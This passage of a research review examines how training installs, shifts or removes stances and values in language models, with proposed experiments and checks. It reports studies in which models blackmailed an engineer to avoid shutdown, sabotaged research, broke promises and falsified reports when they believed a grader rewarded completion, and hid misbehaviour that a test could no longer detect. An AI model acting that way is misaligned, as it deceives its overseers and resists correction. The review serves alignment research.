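In the experiments on facts, connected knowledge usually worked against the new claim, whereas here connected stances moved along with the new one. This fits the idea that associations spread a change while contradictions hinder it. The freezing experiment by Zhang and colleagues adds some support, because a model could change its stance on one topic while its other stances moved less. If the other stances had been holding the first in place, the first should have become harder to change.

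None of these studies counted a stance's logical ties to other beliefs or tested whether stances with more ties are harder to change by training. Stances that rest on factual beliefs, such as whether a policy reduces crime, might be as hard to change as those beliefs.

### Is there an answer to return to?

A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law can recover the inverse square law when told to reason from first principles. No such calculation can lead a model trained to favour low taxes back to its earlier stance. On this view, stances only seem easier to implant than factual beliefs because scrutiny can't expose them as errors.

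The simplest form of the explanation, that models hold no settled stances, is wrong. *Think Again!* (2025) found that models take strong and consistent positions on some topics, such as women's rights and the environment, stay neutral on others, such as religion, and swing between opposite extremes on others, such as free speech. Even firm stances can evidently move, since Terry's original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, yet 100 sports teams were enough to disturb it.

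Models can even return to such stances. When Terry asked the southern model why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, one of its replies was "My response should have been a 9", which was the original model's rating. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), models that discussed a topic with one another drifted towards a default opinion, and the less capable ones were influenced more by this default than by the other speakers. Fine-tuning a Mixtral model on assigned opinions made it keep to them better, which suggests that training can move the default itself.

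Beliefs about the self fit the explanation better. Before training, no core belief dominated the models' answers to the questionnaire, and in six of the ten models the most common belief changed with the system prompt. Political answers also depend on wording, even without training. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), questions phrased in the language of a policy's supporters moved models' stances an average of 0.74 points towards support, while opponents' language moved them 0.23 points towards opposition.

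The stronger version, that an implanted stance would survive scrutiny because there is no truth to find, is still conjecture. Testing it would require putting a politically fine-tuned model through the debates and warnings that the gravity model failed. When an opponent challenged the model trained on the invented consortium, the model repeatedly reversed its answer on whether the consortium existed. But that is a question of fact, so the result is little evidence of how a pure stance would hold up.

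### The training format

Format has the best experimental support of the four, because the worksheet comparison changed the presentation while keeping the sentences the same. Format also matters for facts. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models generalise new knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles. It also found that numbers can be harder to retain than categories. Many implanted facts depend on a number, such as 450°F or 52% to 48%, while a stance is usually a choice between two sides, so this difference could also make facts look more resistant.

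But format can't explain everything. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on questions and answers, it used plausible new facts much better than implausible ones, although both were in the same format. Training on documents can also implant a plausible fact deeply, as the Kansas vote shows.

A conversational format may matter more for stances and self-descriptions than for facts, because an answer in the model's own voice is evidence about what kind of speaker the model is, and an article about factory farming is much weaker evidence. This would explain why the political conversations affected other behaviour and the documents did not, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of content in both formats.

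### What a fair comparison would need

These studies measure change on different scales. The 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B are a change in how often one of six replies wins, starting from 16.7%. Slocum and colleagues report the share of unambiguous answers that fit a false claim, and Graham and colleagues use a judge's rating of political lean. The choice of scale matters even for one set of models. The right-leaning economics training moved GPT-4.1 by 0.186 on the judge's scale, but only from 0.05 to 0.01 on a score based on opinion polls.

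The same rise in percentage points can also be a larger or smaller change in log-odds, depending on where it starts. A 22-point rise adds 1.1 to the log-odds if it goes from 16.7% to 38.7%, but 3.4 if it goes from 1% to 23%. If fine-tuning produced both rises, the first in a self-belief and the second in belief in an unlikely fact, it would have changed the belief in the fact much more.

A fair experiment would start with one model and a set of questions about facts, political stances, preferences and the model itself. Each question would have two possible answers, and the researchers would match questions across domains by the original model's log-odds, so that a stance with 99% probability is compared with a fact with 99% probability. They would train separate copies of the model towards the less likely answer, some on documents and others on conversations, using the same number of tokens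 for each. They would also train copies on neutral text to measure how much the answers change without targeted training.

The tests would also have to be the same across domains. Researchers could measure the change in log-odds on direct questions, then on related questions chosen before training. Since a stance has no true answer, the opponent in a debate would always argue for the model's original answer. A final round of unrelated training would show which changes last. If the differences between domains disappeared once the starting odds and the format were equal, the domain itself would not be the cause.

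Researchers would need a second experiment to separate the effect of disagreement in the texts from that of the domain. They would pretrain small models on documents about an invented country, some giving the year its capital was founded and others arguing over whether to dam its main river. For some models, 95% of the texts would favour one answer to each question, and for others, 55% would. If disagreement rather than domain makes beliefs easy to change, later training should change both answers equally easily within each group of models, and more easily in the 55% group.

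## What follows for training values in and for removing them

A model's value is a lasting disposition that shows in its stances and choices across many questions. A model that argues against the death penalty in one answer has taken a stance. That stance reflects a value only if it recurs when the questions change, guides what the model does as well as what it says, and survives later training. The political experiments mostly tested only whether a stance carried over to new questions. A developer who wants an honest model also needs honesty to guide the model's actions and survive later training.

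### When stances form

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through both stages.

They chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging these estimates gives three numbers per topic. For example, a hypothetical model with 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition on immigration is usually neutral and supports immigration in about a fifth of its answers. The researchers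 call these numbers the model's value on the topic, although they measure only what the model says.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. One training set, WildChat, contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. The other, Alpaca, contains machine-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15.

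The training sets lean the same way. On these topics, 72.3% of the WildChat conversations were neutral, and most of the neutral ones sampled were refusals to take a side. Of the Alpaca examples, 67% were supportive. Developers usually use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could set a model's stances without meaning to.

The shift may have come earlier than 9%. The researchers saved the WildChat models only every 500 steps, or 64,000 examples, so the 9% mark is roughly the first checkpoint.

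Preference optimisation on two standard datasets changed stances less. The table shows the change in support after training on one of them, UltraFeedback, with three algorithms. PPO rewards answers that a separate model scores highly and penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs and also uses the fine-tuned model as a reference. SimPO trains on the pairs without a reference model.

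| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, but some are larger than that. The 0.27 shift for SimPO is about 70% of the 0.38 shift during fine-tuning that they present as large. The small DPO figures also do not show a fall of 0.10 to 0.13 in neutral answers, most of which became opposition on immigration and climate change.

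They explain the generally small changes by the pairs themselves, which differ mainly in style and length and seldom in stance. The DPO loss shows why this matters:

loss = −ln σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since fine-tuning, σ is an S-shaped function and β is a fixed number. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If both answers support immigration, training pushes what they share up and down at once, so the model's stance hardly changes.

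To test this, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. These are the changes in preferred stance for the Llama model previously trained on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
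| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO could almost completely replace a model's stance when the contrast was clear. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly installs others, but the abortion result doesn't fit that conclusion. Opposition rose by 0.90, so it can't have started above 0.10. PPO's weak effect comes at least partly from its penalty, since a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. How far a stance moves therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the stance and the data.

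### Did pretraining fix the values?

One argument is that fine-tuning can do little to change a model's values because pretraining has already fixed them. The argument works only if pretraining gives a model values, fine-tuning struggles to change what the pretraining texts agree on, and those texts agree on the values in question.

There is direct evidence that pretraining shapes how models choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared models with 6.9 billion weights whose training texts differed only in what they contained about AI. The models answered two sets of questions with two options each, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote thousands of documents based on each question in one set and none for the other set. Two of the models were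 trained on such documents, which made up about 1% of their training text.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, questions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, minus texts about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect lasted after both models had identical training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

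But training can shape values without making them permanent. The ordinary model's 45% is close to chance for two options, so the documents moved a model that had no firm position. Timing also mattered little. When Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, the finished assistant made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. If early training made values permanent, the late documents should have been much less effective.

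The evidence on facts partly supports the premise that a belief is harder to change when the texts agree on it. Models often gave up the most implausible claims under scrutiny, which suggests that they retained the well-supported knowledge. Yet heavy training on false texts overturned many beliefs about basic facts, and beliefs about common facts shifted more than those about specialised ones.

The premise that the texts agree on the values is false for politics, where pretraining data contain both sides. It may be true for a value such as the belief that cruelty for its own sake is wrong, which few texts dispute. None of the experiments on facts tested such a value, since the 24 claims used by Slocum and colleagues were all factual.

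It is unproven that values behave like facts in this respect, because the experiments don't show why the inverse square law resists fine-tuning. Nearly all the texts agree on the law, and a model can also derive it from many other things it knows. If agreement explains the resistance, a widely shared value should resist training in the same way. If the connections to other knowledge explain it, a value that follows from nothing else the model knows may be easy to change, however many texts express it.

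A weaker version of the argument has better support: pretraining decides what a model does where later training gives no guidance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training was almost entirely chat and included no tool use. By their account, the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

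### Does easy to set mean easy to undo?

The opposite argument is that because fine-tuning easily sets a model's stances, other training can undo its values just as easily. This follows only if training against a value works about as fast as training for it, and if later training opposes the value.

The single-score calculation used earlier for unlikely claims gives some support to the point about speed. Suppose training raises a stance's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, with the same step size of 0.1. Reaching 0.5 takes about 31 steps, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes another 102, because the push, 1 − *p*, shrinks as the stance becomes likely. When training favors the opposite stance, the push is *p*, which is largest when the original stance is most likely, and the probability falls from 0.9 back to 0.5 in about 31 steps. A developer who keeps training a stance after it has become the model's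 usual answer therefore gets little extra protection, at least in this simple calculation.

A much larger experiment found something similar. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some clerks follow a charter and choose qualified crews in an order that favours those with the least recent work, regardless of cost, while others are motivated by profit and choose the cheapest crew. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and training as an assistant, the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice of crew.

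In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposing motive and repeated the fine-tuning. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and profit choices from 92% to 46%.

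The result is less lopsided than "2% beats 190 million tokens" suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, and every example that could distinguish them supported the same one. A clerk who had read a great deal about the charter and then saw 164 voyages go to cheaper crews might reasonably conclude that price matters here. The charter was also invented, so ordinary pretraining gave it no support, while the researchers acknowledge that models may already lean towards profit. A value that most human writing endorses might take more training to remove.

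The point about opposition depends on the training that comes next. Standard preference data contained few pairs of responses with clearly different stances, and models mostly kept their stances after training on it. The charter result shows that a developer can't rely on this, because a handful of unnoticed conflicting examples may be enough to change a stance.

Beliefs that are easy to set are generally easy to undo, but this did not hold for facts, at least when models faced argument and scrutiny. Plausible false claims were easy to implant and held up under challenge, while implausible ones were hard to implant and easy to dislodge. Values might follow the same pattern, but Bhatia and colleagues only recorded their models' answers and didn't argue with them.

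### Demonstrations, explanations and earlier training

A developer can teach a value by showing the model examples of good behaviour, by training it on texts that describe or explain the value, or by changing the data it is trained on before it becomes an assistant. These methods overlap because a text can both explain and demonstrate a value, and can be used early or late in training.

Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of example answers for training Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in fictional scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. The training scenarios were similar, except in the last row, where a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

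| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the test, but training on them helped little. Training on answers that explained the choice worked far better. The explanations were in the answers themselves, with the model's private reasoning switched off. To produce these answers, the researchers gave the model a temporary instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed it before training. The instruction may therefore have improved the answers in other ways too.

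The advice data are stronger evidence, because advising a troubled user looks quite different from acting alone with access to someone's emails. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations with the same information did, but the two formats were much closer on open questions about the model's values. This is consistent with documents teaching what the value is and conversations teaching the model to speak and act on it. After the training, however, the model still described its own beliefs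 differently from those of "Claude".

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* seemed to favour conversations over documents for changing behaviour, because training on its documents about farming and medicine didn't affect other tasks. Training on the constitution documents did affect behaviour, perhaps because they described how the model itself should act.

Training on documents worked less well for rules that no later example demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had first been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.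 In a second invented setting, a version of Python with strange new rules, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning went on.

These results temper hopes for Model Spec Midtraining, in which a model is trained on text about the rules for its behaviour before fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues credit Li and colleagues, who developed the method, with first showing that this training can steer how a model generalises. Baines and colleagues confirm the effect but find it fragile.

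Changing a model's earlier training has also had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the work of Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and similar tasks but no safety training.

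On the original two-option questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On most tests in ordinary chat, the aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects, and both copies scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on the misaligned documents did best. On agentic tasks, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent.

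At Anthropic, by contrast, the gains from documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. The later training may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded behaviour that the documents also encouraged. Tice and colleagues included safety examples in their later training, while OpenAI did not.

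In the charter experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded assignments that fitted both motives. Without private reasoning, reading the documents then raised charter choices by only 8 points in a Gemma 4 model, compared with 34 points when the model learned from example answers. Early documents may have lasting effects mainly when later training agrees with them, but this is only a conjecture because the models, documents and tests also differed.

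Reinforcement learning can also train values directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Changing behaviour by changing a belief

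A model can also behave better without any change in its values, if it comes to believe that better behaviour serves an aim it already has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this effect to find out models' aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

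A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's wishes. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents never described how AIs responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

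Teaching models a belief about only the grader's preferences didn't work in early trials, because the models assumed that other parties shared those preferences. A model that adopted the grader's favourite coding style might have been trying to please its users instead.

In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. The researchers tested two checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training.

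| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column gives the difference between the two rates in log-odds, the scale that Højmark and colleagues use for coding style. The late checkpoint also falsified reports far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b after training that encouraged cheating on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 points for the original model.

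Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. A developer who saw only that improvement might think the model had become honest, but the opposite documents show that its honesty depended on a factual belief about graders, which can change.

The method has weaknesses. The promise test resembled situations in the documents, and in some settings models failed to recall what they had learned. When the researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

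The experiment also suggests that an implanted fact will change behaviour when it bears on the model's goals. Documents about factory farming may have had little effect on other tasks because they were irrelevant to those goals. The grader's preferences, by contrast, are highly relevant to a model that seeks the grader's approval.

### What removing a value can mean

A developer who wants to remove a value may suppress its expression, strengthen a rival or never teach it.

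Kutasov and colleagues suppressed misbehaviour when they trained on scenarios close to their own test. The training lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but didn't improve scores on a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Suppression is worse than a partial success because the test that revealed the problem can no longer detect it.

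Strengthening a rival value can reverse a model's choices while leaving the old value easy to find. After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter model chose profit, but in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before. It also followed the charter much less often as doing so became more expensive. The charter may still have influenced its choices when following it cost little, though a model choosing only on price would also be less consistent when prices were similar. With reinforcement learning and private reasoning, a charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

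Never teaching a value is harder to define than never teaching a fact. Tice and colleagues came closest when they removed texts about AI and texts that portray other intelligent beings in a bad light. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples reduced them much further, to 9%. A model can't supply a dangerous recipe it never learned, but a model that never read about AIs deceiving their overseers still has to choose whether to deceive its own when it has the chance, and it can draw on everything else it has read about ambition, fear and loyalty.

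None of these studies compares a model that has lost a value with one that never had it, so they leave open whether a removed value returns. The closest evidence is about narrower behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of harmful training brought back misaligned behaviour that benign training had removed, but that behaviour had itself come from fine-tuning. At Anthropic, misbehaviour stayed low during reinforcement learning, but that training also discouraged it.

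The invented charter would suit a direct test of whether a removed value leaves a trace, because no model has been trained on it before. Researchers could train one model on the charter documents, then train it to pursue profit until it no longer followed the charter. A second model would receive only the profit training. The researchers would then train both models on the same few examples of following the charter, or on the same unrelated text. If the first model began following the charter sooner than the second, some trace of the earlier training must have remained.

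That trace might be knowledge of the rules rather than a preference for following them. To check, one could train a third model on text that describes the charter as a historical curiosity no clerk obeys, then give it the profit training too. Only a difference between the first and third models would be evidence that the value had survived.

### Checks before calling a value installed or removed

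Each of these checks addresses a way in which the models described here could have misled their developers.

1. Use cases in which the value conflicts with another plausible motive. The charter and profit models would have looked identical on the assignments used to train them.
2. Observe actions as well as statements. In conversation, the charter model gave no sign that it had started choosing profit.
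3. Test in situations unlike the training, with tools, unfamiliar roles and a different name for the AI. Keep some tests out of training altogether, and include rules that no example has demonstrated.
4. Change what the model believes about its grader. Train two copies on opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, and check that their behaviour hardly differs.
5. Argue against the value and give the model reasons to abandon it, as researchers did with implanted facts.
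6. Train the model further, on unrelated material and on a small share of conflicting examples, then repeat the tests. A value that 2% of the data can reverse needs protection in every later round of training.
7. Compare the result with a model that received the same training without the material meant to teach or remove the value, and repeat both runs several times. Baines and colleagues mostly had one run per condition, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat theirs.
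8. Before calling a value removed, try to bring it back. Use several kinds of prompt and training data, and measure how quickly it returns compared with how quickly a model that never had it learns it.
9. Run enough trials to detect rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. An agent that faces the same temptation 100,000 times could then give in about 1,000 times.
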